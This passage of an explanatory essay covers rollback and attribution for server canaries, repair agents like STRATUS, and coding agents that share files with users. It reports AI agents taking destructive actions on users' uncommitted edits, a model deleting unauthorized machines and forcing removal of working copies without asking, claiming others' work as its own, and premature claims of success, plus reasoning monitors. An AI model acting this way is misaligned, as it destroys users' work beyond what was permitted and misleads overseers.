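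The non-personal group also used ChatGPT every day, so the trial measures the effect of personal conversation rather than of chatbot use in general. The analysis excludes more than half of those who enrolled, mostly because they didn't complete the tasks or surveys. The answers are also stated preferences, which may not match whom people turn to when they are having a bad week.

Shi and colleagues' shorter experiments show how much the reference matters. Participants spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of the AI group said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of the human group. Before the conversation, about 68 percent of the AI group and 62 percent of the human group had preferred AI. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from people warming to humans after talking to one, rather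 than from a pull towards AI.

Other results suggest that opinions can shift even when nobody intends to influence them. *The AI's Poker Face* (October 2026), an experiment with voice assistants, reports that even a non-directive assistant shifted opinions relative to a control group that didn't talk to an assistant. The shift was about as large as in one of the two conditions where the assistant leaned a particular way (0.37 against 0.38 on the study's scale), while opinions in the control group barely moved. A designer therefore can't assume that an assistant has no effect on opinions just because it doesn't promote a position.

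Some of these shifts fade on their own. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a shift that fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 when researchers asked people again five to ten months later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a much smaller experiment, reports a shift in moral judgements that was still present after two weeks. An assistant trying to reverse a shift would need to know how much of it remained.

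*DeliberationBench* (2026) uses a different kind of reference. It compares opinion changes after a conversation with an AI to those in earlier Deliberative Polls, in which people discuss an issue in depth before giving their views. Comparison with a control group, which chats with the AI about travel, shows how far the AI moved people. Comparison with the polls gives some indication of whether they moved as they would after careful discussion. This depends on accepting the polls as a model of good opinion change, but under it, at least some influence can count as welcome.

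Shi and colleagues suggest that an assistant in an emotional conversation could encourage the user to contact other people as well. This also influences the user, and it works against a shift the assistant may have caused, but she can see the suggestion and ignore it. If the assistant instead quietly became less sympathetic until she gave up on it, that might restore the same percentage, but she would have no way of knowing why.

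## Rolling back a server change when an error rate rises

Companies that run online services face the attribution problem when they update their software. After an automated system installs a new version on live servers, a health metric such as the share of failed requests may get worse, and the system then has to decide whether to restore the old version. The update is a plausible cause. New programs and configurations trigger most of Google's incidents, according to *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's workbook on running reliable services. But errors also rise when a supplier's system fails or too many customers arrive at once, and restoring the old version doesn't fix either problem.

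### Comparing changed servers with unchanged ones

The usual method is a canary release. The system installs the change on a small share of the servers, called the canary, and leaves a control group of similar servers unchanged. Both groups handle real traffic at the same time, so a supplier's failure should affect them equally and not distort the comparison. The control group provides an estimate of the inaction baseline from running machines instead of a predictive model.

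A canary also limits the damage. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20 percent of its requests but receives only 5 percent of the traffic, so the service as a whole fails 1 percent. That overall rate might look like normal variation, so engineers need separate error rates for the canary and the rest of the service. Canary releases are common. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that CloudKitchens releases over 80 percent of its service updates this way, and they expect the practice to matter more as AI writes more of the code. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services.

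If engineers know the error rates before and after the change, they can calculate its effect as a difference-in-differences:

Effect = (canary after − canary before) − (control after − control before)

Suppose the error rate rises from 1.0% to 3.0% on the changed servers and from 1.0% to 2.5% on the others. The effect of the change is (3.0 − 1.0) − (2.5 − 1.0) = 0.5 percentage points. Something else caused the remaining 1.5 points.

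A simpler system might reverse any change when the error rate passes 2%. It would attribute the whole 2-point rise to the update and restore the old version, and the error rate would then stay at 2.5%. Since that is still above 2%, if the system kept applying its rule, it would remove the previous update and then the one before that, although neither had caused the rise.

The threshold can also miss a harmful change or remove a helpful one. In the table, both groups start at 1.0% in every case.

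| What else is happening | Changed servers | Other servers | Effect of the change | Rule that reverts above 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic surge | 3.0% | 2.5% | +0.5 points | reverts |
| Quiet night | 0.9% | 0.3% | +0.6 points | keeps |
| Supplier outage | 2.2% | 3.0% | −0.8 points | reverts |

During the supplier outage, the rule removes the update because its servers look unhealthy, even though the update is protecting them. Google's canary service avoids this by checking whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control, rather than whether either group is healthy in absolute terms (ACM Queue, *Canary analysis*, 2018).

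The system should usually remove the update that added 0.5 points, because reverting a few servers is easy and nobody has come to rely on the new version. But if the update closes a serious security hole, the operators may prefer to keep it and accept the extra errors while they fix them. The system should respond differently to the other 1.5 points, for example by finding out what has happened to the supplier.

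### Groups that don't match, and changes that spread

The calculation is accurate only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the update. Newly restarted servers can be slower than ones that have been running for weeks, because they haven't yet stored frequently used data. Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta*, about a canary tool that Google built with Netflix, therefore describes comparing the canary with newly started servers that run the old code, rather than with the existing production servers.

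Subtracting the earlier error rates removes a constant difference between the groups, but the result can still be wrong if the groups are poorly matched. Suppose the changed servers had started at 1.4% and ended at 3.2%, while the others again went from 1.0% to 2.5%. If the surge adds 1.5 points everywhere, the changed servers should have reached 2.9%, so the update made things worse by 0.3 points. If the surge multiplies errors by 2.5, they should have reached 3.5%, so the update made things better by 0.3 points. The estimated effect depends on which assumption is used, unless both groups start at the same error rate.

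Some systems have no control group. They replace every server at once and compare errors before and after. Google calls this risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change in the metrics. After a Monday release, for example, the system may compare a working day with a weekend. The choice of metric can cause a similar error. If the system judges a 30-minute canary by errors per hour, half of that hour falls before the release, and an unrelated failure during that half can make the canary look bad.

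The comparison also assumes no spillover, meaning that the update doesn't affect the control servers. Suppose the new version sends so many queries to a shared database that every server's error rate rises by 1.5 points, and that the canary's rises by another 0.5. The readings are again 3.0% and 2.5%, and the calculated effect is again 0.5 points, but this time the update caused all of the rise. Rolling it back would return both groups to 1.0%.

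Engineers can't distinguish this case from the traffic surge using the four error rates alone. They can look for signs of spillover, such as the load on the database, or roll back the canary and see whether the control group recovers too. Google advises checking the service against absolute targets as well as comparing the two groups, since both can get worse together. It strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results.

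### Noise

Even with well-matched groups and no spillover, the two error rates will differ by chance. If each group handles 10,000 requests, and 3.0% fail in the updated group and 2.5% in the other, a 95 percent confidence interval for the effect runs from about 0.05 to 0.95 percentage points. With 1,000 requests each, it runs from about −0.9 to 1.9, so the update might have reduced errors. These ranges treat each failure as independent, but real failures tend to come in bursts, so the true uncertainty is usually larger.

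Spinnaker, a widely used release system, compares readings from the canary and baseline servers using a Mann-Whitney U test, according to its documentation page *How canary judgment works*. The test ranks all the readings together and checks whether one group's tend to rank higher. Spinnaker then labels each metric "High", "Low" or "Pass". A "Pass" means only that the test found no significant difference, which can easily happen when the canary is small.

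Checking more metrics makes false alarms more likely. If a system tests 12 unrelated metrics and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent. Google suggests using perhaps no more than a dozen and choosing those closest to what users notice, such as failed requests and slow responses. It warns that operators may ignore or disable a canary process that raises too many false alarms.

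Kayenta combines its metrics into a score from 0 to 100. According to *Google Taps Netflix for Open Source Canary Analysis*, a high score lets the release continue, a low one triggers a rollback, and one in between goes to a person. That seems a sensible use of people's time, since the statistics help least with middle scores.

### STRATUS, an agent that undoes its failed repairs

A canary tests a change that somebody has already written. Since 2025, researchers have also built language-model agents that find a fault in a live cloud system, choose a repair and make it. An undo rule matters more for these agents than for a release tool, because their first repair is often wrong.

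Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a system with separate agents for detecting a failure, diagnosing it, repairing it and undoing the repair. It measures how bad a state s is with a severity score:

μ(s) = w₁ · A + w₂ · V + w₃ · L

STRATUS scores the severity of a system's state using the number of alerts (A), broken service guarantees (V), and unhealthy machines (L), each with a positive weight. A complete crash has infinite severity. STRATUS records the state before a repair, runs up to 20 commands, and calculates the score again. It keeps the repair if the score is the same or lower, and undoes it if the score is higher.

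STRATUS judges a repair only by the severity at its end. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, and STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, a bad software image raises the severity from 15 to 30, and STRATUS undoes the change, returning the severity to 15. Judging only the end avoids the problem with the half-built power plant, where a penalty applied at each step counted a danger that the agent was about to remove.

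The trigger compares the severity score before and after each repair, with no control group, so it doesn't separate the agent's effect from background change. Its baseline is the starting state, reset at each repair. Suppose the score is 15 and a good repair lowers it by 4 while a traffic surge raises it by 6. The score is now 17, so STRATUS undoes the repair, which leaves the score at 21. If instead a bad repair adds 3 while an outage elsewhere ends and removes 5, the score falls to 13 and STRATUS keeps the repair.

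Chen and colleagues prove that between repairs the severity never exceeds its initial level. But the proof assumes that the state stays the same while the agents are only observing it, and a live service can get worse during that time. The limit of 20 commands shortens that time but doesn't help STRATUS recognize that the service is getting worse.

In tests with GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems (69.2 percent) in the AIOpsLab benchmark and 9 of 18 (50 percent) in ITBench. The next best agents solved 46.2 percent and 9.2 percent. When STRATUS could retry without undoing its failed attempts, it solved only 3 of the AIOpsLab problems, and with no retries it solved 2. This is good evidence for undoing a failed repair before trying another, though it comes from only 13 problems.

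Removing the undo did not change the number of problems solved on ITBench. In 8 of the 18 problems, restarting the failed components was enough because the benchmark's fault injector didn't recognize them afterwards. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting might not work against a persistent fault in a real system.

### Repair agents in a noisier environment

Earlier benchmarks mostly put one fault into an otherwise quiet system, where a before-and-after comparison works best. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), a group that includes several of the STRATUS researchers, built 90 problems for *SREGym* and ran them with and without unrelated disturbances. In the noisy runs, two disturbances began every five minutes and lasted two minutes each. The table shows the share of repairs that worked.

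| Agent and model | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% |

Clark and colleagues credit undo-and-retry for STRATUS's top score in the runs without noise. Its score fell to 61.1 percent with noise, and two results suggest that the cause wasn't STRATUS undoing good repairs, though noise could have that effect. STRATUS with Kimi K2.5 did no worse with noise. When STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 began with a wrong diagnosis, it averaged 3.82 repair attempts without noise and only 1.61 with it, whereas needless undoing should have led to more attempts. The researchers found that all the agents tend to pursue the first plausible anomaly, which may be one of the disturbances. Nobody seems to have tested the trigger directly by counting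 how many of the repairs it reversed were correct.

*AOI* (2026) criticizes STRATUS for tying reasoning too closely to execution. It splits the work among an observer that can't run commands, a probe that can't change anything and an executor restricted to approved actions. This limits the damage the agent can do, but it doesn't estimate how much of a later change in a metric the agent caused. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) rolls back when an action fails or a group of actions aborts. A failed command is easy to attribute because the agent issued it. Attribution is harder when a command succeeds just before errors rise, and deciding whether to abort then still requires comparing the error rate with what it would have been without the command.

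Some benchmarks have begun to score whether an agent caused a recovery. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) credits an agent with a repair only if the agent finishes before the benchmark removes the fault itself. *Incident-Arena* (2026) reports a best result of 65 percent on 20 tasks, from GPT-6 Astra. Common failures included repairs that didn't last and premature claims of success. An agent that relies on comparing a metric before and after a repair can make both mistakes, because the metric can improve by itself for a few minutes.

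An agent could use the canary method by repairing one of ten failing servers and comparing it with the other nine. Customers on those nine would wait longer for the fix, and the comparison isn't possible when the fault is in a single shared database. In that case, the agent could reverse the repair and see whether the errors return, but this risks another outage to learn what caused the last one.

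### Undo logs and compensating transactions

To undo its work, a system needs a record of what it did. In the 1980s, database researchers worked out a way to undo sagas, their name for long jobs made of many smaller transactions. Each transaction has a compensating transaction that reverses its effects. If the fourth transaction fails, the system runs the compensating transactions for the third, second and first, in that order.

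The order of undoing matters because later steps build on earlier ones. Suppose a service runs on 4 servers, and an agent adds 2 and then doubles the total, making 12. Halving the total and then subtracting 2 restores the original 4, but subtracting 2 first and then halving gives 5. When steps run in parallel, nobody knows their order in advance, so the log has to record it. *Static vs Dynamic SAGAs* (2010) describes a version that uses this record to run the compensations in the reverse order of the steps.

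STRATUS logs its actions in a stack and undoes the latest first, restoring the affected resource to its earlier state each time. A log can instead store the inverse of each action. In *Rebooting Microreboot*, for example, the inverse of adding N servers is removing N servers. The two methods give different results if someone else has since changed the same resource. Suppose an agent raises the number of servers from 10 to 15, and an engineer then adds 3 more to handle rising traffic. Restoring the earlier state would return the number to 10 and remove the engineer's servers too, whereas applying the inverse would remove 5 servers and leave 13.

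The opposite operation is therefore better at undoing only the agent's changes. STRATUS has a lock that stops its own agents from making changes at the same time, but when it restores a resource, it could still overwrite an edit by an engineer working outside the system. The same risk arises with files that people and agents both edit. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes recording everything each task reads and writes. Aborting a task would then undo its changes and any other tasks that had read them, while unrelated work continued.

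Later work that depends on a change is sometimes a reason not to undo it. *Mnemosyne* (2026) describes a system that rejects a compensation if it would leave a valid record depending on an invalid one. Suppose an agent creates a customer account by mistake and the customer then places an order. Removing the account would leave the order without an owner, so the system has to deal with the order first or leave the account in place.

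*SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to language-model agents, using logged inputs, outputs and context to work out what to compensate. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that some of SagaLLM's operations rely on prompts and so are open to hallucination, and argues that designers can't depend on a language model to reverse failed operations. This seems right for mechanical steps like subtracting 5 servers. A model might still help decide whether to undo, since a fixed rule can't take into account why an engineer made a change.

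The log can also be wrong. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied lost acknowledgments, where a remote server carries out a request but its confirmation never arrives. For example, an agent renewing a subscription sees a timeout, tries again and charges the customer twice. If it instead assumes the charge went through and issues a refund, it may give away money it never took.

Agents using two small open-weight models completed 83.5 percent of the test workflows when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation was missing, they recovered in only 46.7 percent of the cases they could otherwise handle. Retrying produced duplicate effects in 53.3 percent of trials. Attaching a unique key to each request can prevent this by letting the server detect and ignore repeats. The duplicates disappeared on the three services that supported such keys, but on the others the agent would have to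 check what the server had done before deciding whether there was anything to undo.

### Actions with no inverse

A compensating transaction reverses a step only "to the extent possible", as *A Reversible Perspective on Petri Nets and Event Structures* (2023) puts it. Other people may see the effects of a step before the system reverses it. Even an ordinary rollback doesn't help the customers whose requests failed while the bad version was running. For some actions, the agent can't undo most of the effect.

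| Action | What the agent can do afterwards | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a message | Send a correction | People have read the original |
| Publishes a software package | Withdraw it and publish a fixed version | Copies on other people's machines |
| Charges a card | Refund the money | Any harm from being short of money meanwhile |
| Reveals a password | Replace the password | Anything an intruder has already copied |
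| Deletes a file with no backup | Try to recreate it | Whatever nobody can recreate |

Restoring a clean copy of the agent's own system doesn't undo any of these effects outside it, so *Mnemosyne* pairs such restores with compensation, such as a correction or refund. Compensation is a new action with its own effects, and it can make matters worse. If an agent sends a confusing message to 5,000 customers, a second message may confuse them further.

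Few agents can undo even their reversible effects. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, reports that rollback is the rarest capability it examined, and that reversing effects outside the agent, such as payments and deletions, is rarer still. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) identifies rollback as the part of its design that current production software is furthest from supporting. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that the evidence for rollback and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

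Designers can avoid some of the problem by restricting what the agent does. STRATUS rejects commands it can't undo, or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. *Rebooting Microreboot* leaves irreversible actions out of its default set. If the task itself is to send a message or publish a package, the agent can first check everything it can still reverse, then ask a person to approve the final step. It can also send the message to 50 of the 5,000 customers first. If they write back confused, it can't recall those 50 messages, but it can rewrite the message before sending it to the rest.

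## Coding agents that share files with people

A coding agent is a language model that writes and edits programs by running commands on a computer. It often works on a project while its user is editing the same files. To undo its own work, the agent needs to know which lines are its own. A shared file has no control group like the one in a canary release, because the agent and the user are changing a single copy. But edits to a file are in one respect easier to attribute than changes in an error rate, which combines everyone's effects into one number, because two people's edits usually fall on different lines.

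### Ten lines by the agent and three by the user

Most programmers keep their projects in Git, which stores past versions. They save a version by committing it, and Git can restore it later. Changes made since the last commit exist only in the working files.

Suppose an agent changes 10 lines of a file to add discount codes to an online shop. While the agent works, the user changes 3 other lines to correct the sales tax but doesn't commit them. The user then gives up on discount codes and asks the agent to undo its changes.

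| What the agent does | Agent's 10 lines | User's 3 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Restores the last commit | gone | gone |
| Applies the inverse of its own edits | gone | still there |
| Leaves the file alone | still there | still there |

The file differs from the last commit by 13 lines. An agent using the starting-state baseline would count all 13 as deviations and restore the commit, erasing the tax correction. Under the inaction baseline, only the agent's 10 lines count, provided the user would have corrected the tax even if the agent had done nothing. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent has no reason to remove anything except the user's request.

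The answer changes if the user corrected the tax before the agent began. Those 3 lines are then part of the agent's starting state, but the last commit doesn't include them, so restoring that commit undoes the user's correction. To avoid this, the agent can copy each file before first editing it and use that copy as its reference instead of the last commit.

### Subtracting one set of edits

Let B be the file just before the agent's edit, A the file just after it, and C the file now. To undo only its own edit, the agent compares the three versions part by part:

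- If C matches A, nobody has changed this part since the agent wrote it, so the agent restores B.
- If B matches A, the agent never changed this part, so it keeps C.
- If C matches B but not A, somebody has already undone the edit, so there is nothing to do.
- If all three differ, the agent and the user have both edited this part, and the comparison gives no answer.

Programmers call this a three-way merge, and Git's revert command uses it to undo a committed change. In the shop example, the merge removes the agent's 10 lines and keeps the user's 3. An agent that has edited the file several times repeats the comparison for each edit, starting with the latest, as with the server undo logs.

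The method assumes that the agent made every difference between B and A, which can be false if the user saves a change while the agent is preparing its own. Suppose the agent reads the file, spends 40 seconds working out a new version, and writes the whole file back. If the user saved the tax correction 20 seconds in, the agent has erased it without deciding to revert anything. The agent can reduce this risk by rereading the file just before it writes and stopping if the contents have changed.

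### Edits that overlap or depend on each other

Suppose the agent raises a time limit in the file from 30 seconds to 60, and the user then changes the 60 to 45. If the user asks the agent to undo its work, the limit could go back to 30, its original value, or stay at 45, the user's most recent choice. Subtracting the agent's contribution, which worked earlier for a server count, would give 45 − 30 = 15 seconds, a value nobody chose. The right value depends on why the user picked 45, so the agent should ask.

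Edits can also conflict without touching the same lines. Say the agent's 10 lines rename a function from "total" to "total_price", and the user's 3 new lines call it by its new name. A three-way merge finds no overlap, so it restores the old name and keeps the user's lines, which now call a function that doesn't exist. Without the agent's edit, the user would not have written those lines in this form. Running the project's tests after the merge would probably reveal the problem, but the user would still have to choose between keeping the rename and changing the new lines.

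### Training agents to leave a user's edits alone

Since late 2025, OpenAI has trained and tested its coding models on conflicts of this kind. It describes the work in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), its Codex models, which specialize in programming, were more likely to attempt data-destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. OpenAI also warns that simple instructions such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can hide dangerous commands. It lists four:

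| Command | What it does | What it can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf` | Deletes a folder and everything in it without asking | Any file with no copy elsewhere |
| `git clean -xfd` | Deletes files that Git doesn't track, including those on its ignore list | New files and local settings |
| `git reset --hard` | Returns tracked files to a committed version | Uncommitted edits |
| `git push --force` | Replaces the shared history with the local one | Colleagues' commits |

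In the shop example, the agent would restore the last commit with `git reset --hard`. Colleagues' commits often survive on their own machines, but an uncommitted edit may exist nowhere else, so discarding it counts as an action with no inverse.

OpenAI doesn't explain why a user's edits made its models more destructive. One possible reason is that an agent treats changes it has no record of making as errors. Restoring the last commit then returns the project to a state the agent recognizes.

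To discourage this, OpenAI added a simulated user to the agent's reinforcement learning. The simulated user made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent received a reward if it didn't revert them. The reward depends on who made a change, not on how far the project has moved from any baseline, so the agent can rewrite as much code as its task requires. The training software can apply this rule accurately because it can identify the simulated user's edits, but a deployed agent must work out for itself who made each edit.

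OpenAI then measured how well its models preserved a user's edits and avoided destructive actions. GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, GPT-5.1-Codex 0.70 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 0.75, where higher is better. OpenAI describes the simulated edits as part of the training of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If the two older models had no such training, scores rose by 0.04 without it and by 0.05 when it was introduced, which is weak evidence that the training caused the second gain. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2-Codex had the same kind of training and scored 0.76.

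The next model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 0.88. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) also describes new instructions in Codex CLI, the command-line version of the company's agent, meant to make the model clarify conflicting edits with the user before it continues. OpenAI later explained that it had tested and deployed earlier models with extra prompting of this sort. The score may therefore be due as much to the instructions as to the training. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to publish results for the same model with and without the instructions.

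### Undoing only the agent's own work

An agent can do well on that test by leaving unfamiliar lines alone, but in the shop example it must also find and remove its own 10 lines. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) notes that destructive actions can be especially common when agents revert or clean up files in workspaces that users or other agents are still changing. OpenAI wants an agent to distinguish its own work from the user's, protect the user's by default, and recover from mistakes. It therefore trained its agents to revert their own changes at the end of long sessions while protecting a simulated user's work.

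It tested this on difficult long sessions and reported two more scores, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) extends by one model:

| Model | Destructive action avoidance | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex avoided destructive actions far better than GPT-5.2-Codex but did worse on both measures of reversion. A model can learn to leave a user's edits alone during ordinary work without learning to distinguish them from its own edits when it has to delete something.

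OpenAI doesn't define the two reversion scores precisely. If both are shares of sessions, and "perfect reversion" means only that the agent removed all its own changes, GPT-5.5 could have succeeded on both measures in anywhere from 9 percent (0.52 + 0.57 − 1) to 52 percent of sessions. It seems more likely that a perfect reversion also requires the user's work to survive. Otherwise, an agent could score 1 by restoring the last commit every time, and the older models' low scores would be surprising given how easy that is.

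On that reading, in 35 percent of sessions GPT-5.4 Thinking preserved the user's work but failed to revert its own cleanly, compared with only 5 percent for GPT-5.5. Most of the progress therefore came from removing the agent's changes more completely. The risk to the user hardly changed, since GPT-5.5 still failed to preserve the user's work in 43 percent of these sessions.

OpenAI ran these tests on its own models and published no margins of error with the scores. With 100 sessions per model, for example, the gap between 0.88 and 0.86 could easily be chance, but a rise from 0.18 to 0.52 almost certainly wouldn't be. The users are also simulated. A real person can see that the agent is about to delete something and stop it, but can make stranger edits than a simulation would.

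### Protecting the user's work and finishing the task

An agent that does nothing never overwrites anyone's work, so avoiding overwrites is a poor target on its own. Similarly, a very heavy impact penalty can produce an agent that never moves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds a score for completing a difficult task without overwriting the data the agent should protect. The test environment inserts user changes that are likely to cause trouble. OpenAI also trained the GPT-5.6 models to protect such changes without the additional cautious prompting that earlier models relied on.

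If the scores are shares of trials, they divide each model's results into three outcomes:

| Model | Finished, user's data safe | Data safe, task not finished correctly | Overwrote the user's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 39% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 32% | 41% | 27% |

OpenAI points out that Sol, the largest of the three new models, matches GPT-5.5 on the combined score. But the combined score gives an agent the same zero for an unfinished task as for lost work, and users are unlikely to regard the two as equally bad. Suppose a finished task is worth 1, an unfinished one 0, and overwriting the user's data costs L. The average result per trial is then:

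- GPT-5.5: 0.44 − 0.12L
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.44 − 0.17L

GPT-5.5 does better than Sol whenever lost work carries any penalty. Doing nothing would be better than using Sol once L exceeds about 2.6, and better than using GPT-5.5 once L exceeds about 3.7. These thresholds apply only to a test full of awkward conflicts. In everyday use, conflicts are rarer and the agents do much less damage per task. Sol's lower avoidance score may also reflect the missing prompts, since OpenAI doesn't report how Sol performs with them.

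GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. OpenAI reports that it is significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data, in realistic browsing and professional computer environments. This result is encouraging, but it covers a wider range of behaviour, such as unauthorized transactions, and is a different measurement from the reversion scores.

### Mistaking someone else's work for the agent's own

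An agent can follow a sensible rule and still delete the wrong lines. If it intends to revert only its own changes but mistakenly believes it wrote the tax correction, it will remove all 13 lines and think it did so correctly.

OpenAI found signs of this mistake in GPT-5.5 before releasing it. It cut off real internal coding sessions partway and had both GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 continue from the same point. A simulator supplied outside tools' responses so the models couldn't damage anything real. An automated monitor then checked for misaligned behaviour and rated its severity from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 was slightly worse than GPT-5.4 Thinking in several categories, and one of the statistically significant increases was in acting as though pre-existing work was its own.

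Nearly all of these problems were minor. The monitor assigned severity 3 to 0.01 percent of cases for both models and never assigned severity 4. But GPT-5.5 also had the best reversion scores so far, so doing well on a test of separating two people's work evidently doesn't rule out confusing their work elsewhere.

A more serious case came from internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol. A user had authorized it to delete three named remote virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on shared hardware. Sol couldn't find machines with those names where it looked. Without asking, it chose three others, stopped their running processes, and forcibly removed working copies of the project. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of the machines might be lost, and it stopped after the user objected, according to OpenAI's summary.

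The user gave permission to delete particular machines, but Sol treated it as permission to delete any three. Git normally refuses to remove a working copy that contains uncommitted changes, and forcing the removal overrides that check. Sol had two natural points to stop, first when it found no machines with the given names and again before it forced the removal. It considered whether the loss was reversible only after it had deleted the files.

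OpenAI attributes this kind of behaviour to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively, so that the model assumes an action is allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it. OpenAI defines severity 3 actions as those that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. It says Sol takes such actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely, and advises users to supervise Sol's work, particularly over long sessions.

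In *The Agentic Blast Radius*, a blog post about file deletions by Sol, Vaughan (2026) puts the rate of destructive behaviour in OpenAI's simulations at 0.019 percent for Sol and 0.003 percent for GPT-5.5. The direction of the change is better established than its size, because the GPT-5.5 card had given a higher severity 3 rate for that model, and OpenAI warns that the severity levels in different cards aren't directly comparable. Severity 3 also includes actions that destroy nothing, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service.

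### Walls around the agent

Vaughan argues that users should rely on layers of protection outside the model, including a sandbox, rules about which actions need approval, and automatic detection of dangerous commands. A sandbox restricts what the agent's commands can reach. By default, OpenAI's sandbox for local use blocks network access and confines the agent's edits to the current workspace.

This protects the user's photographs and other projects, but not the 3 lines of tax code. Those lines are in the same workspace as the agent's 10 lines, and the agent can't do its job without permission to edit the file that contains them. Approval rules fit this case better because they can require a person to confirm `git reset --hard` wherever it runs. They are less useful against an agent that rewrites the whole file with an ordinary edit.

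Giving the agent its own copy of the project is a stronger protection. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex runs in an isolated container, where it can't reach the user's computer. If the user is working on a laptop to correct the sales tax in a file, the agent can damage its own copy of that file without affecting the correction. The user combines the two versions when the agent has finished. The conflicts over time limits and renamed functions remain, but they come up when somebody is looking at them and both versions still exist.

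A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may also catch a destructive plan before the agent carries it out. OpenAI tested whether a monitor that sees only this reasoning can tell when a coding agent mishandles a user's protected changes. The monitor did this much better for Sol than for GPT-5.5, because Sol describes planned deletions and reversions more explicitly. OpenAI cautions that this makes the behaviour easier to observe and doesn't necessarily mean it happens more often. A monitor can prevent a loss like that of the tax correction only if it reads the reasoning before the agent acts, because reviewing the session afterwards can only show how the correction disappeared.

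### What version history records

Version history gives a coding agent only part of the information it needs about who wrote what. Each commit carries a name, an email address and a time, and Git's blame command shows which commit last changed each line.

The name on a commit comes from the settings of whoever makes it. An agent working through its user's account usually commits under the user's name unless somebody has configured a separate one. If a person and two agents share an account this way, all their commits carry the same name.

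Blame also shows who last changed a line, which may not be who wrote it. Suppose the user writes a 100-line file and the agent then runs a tool that adjusts the spacing on every line. Blame now attributes all 100 lines to the agent's commit. If the agent deleted "its own" lines on this evidence, it would delete the user's entire file.

Before anyone commits, Git can show that 13 lines have changed but not who changed them. An agent can help distinguish its changes from other people's by logging its own edits and attributing the remaining changes to somebody else. The log can miss some of the agent's changes, since a command that installs a package or reformats code may alter files the agent never opened. The agent could compare the whole project before and after each command, but it would wrongly attribute to itself any edit the user saved while the command was running.

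Long sessions may make this harder. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can work over millions of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) by condensing earlier parts of a session. A condensed account might record that the agent "updated the checkout page" but leave out which lines it changed. OpenAI's reversion tests use long sessions, so forgetting may contribute to the low scores, though we can't tell how much from the scores alone. If the agent logged its changes in a file, it would not have to rely on memory to identify them.

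Unsaved work does not appear in any of these records. If the user has typed the tax correction but not saved it, the agent sees only its own 10 changed lines on the disk, so restoring the last commit looks safe. The user's editor still holds an older version of the file with the correction in it. After the restore, depending on the editor, it may warn the user about the conflict or save its own version over the one on the disk.

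The same accident can remove the agent's work. If the user's editor loaded the file before the agent changed it, the agent's 10 lines disappear when the user saves. The user may have wanted them gone, or may not have known they existed. The records look the same in both cases, so the agent needs to ask before it restores anything. If it restored the lines automatically, it could be interfering with a deliberate decision.

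### When to ask and when to go ahead

Asking too often is also a problem, because an agent that asked about every line would be safe but nearly useless. OpenAI tests agents for destructive actions, and it also checks whether they seek unnecessary confirmation when a task is already clear, which it treats as a way of avoiding the task.

A rough calculation shows where the balance might lie. Suppose the agent is p sure that some lines are its own. Deleting them costs the user L minutes if they were the user's work. Leaving them costs c minutes of tidying if they were the agent's. A question costs q minutes. The expected costs are:

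- (1 − p) · L for deleting the lines
- p · c for leaving them
- q for asking

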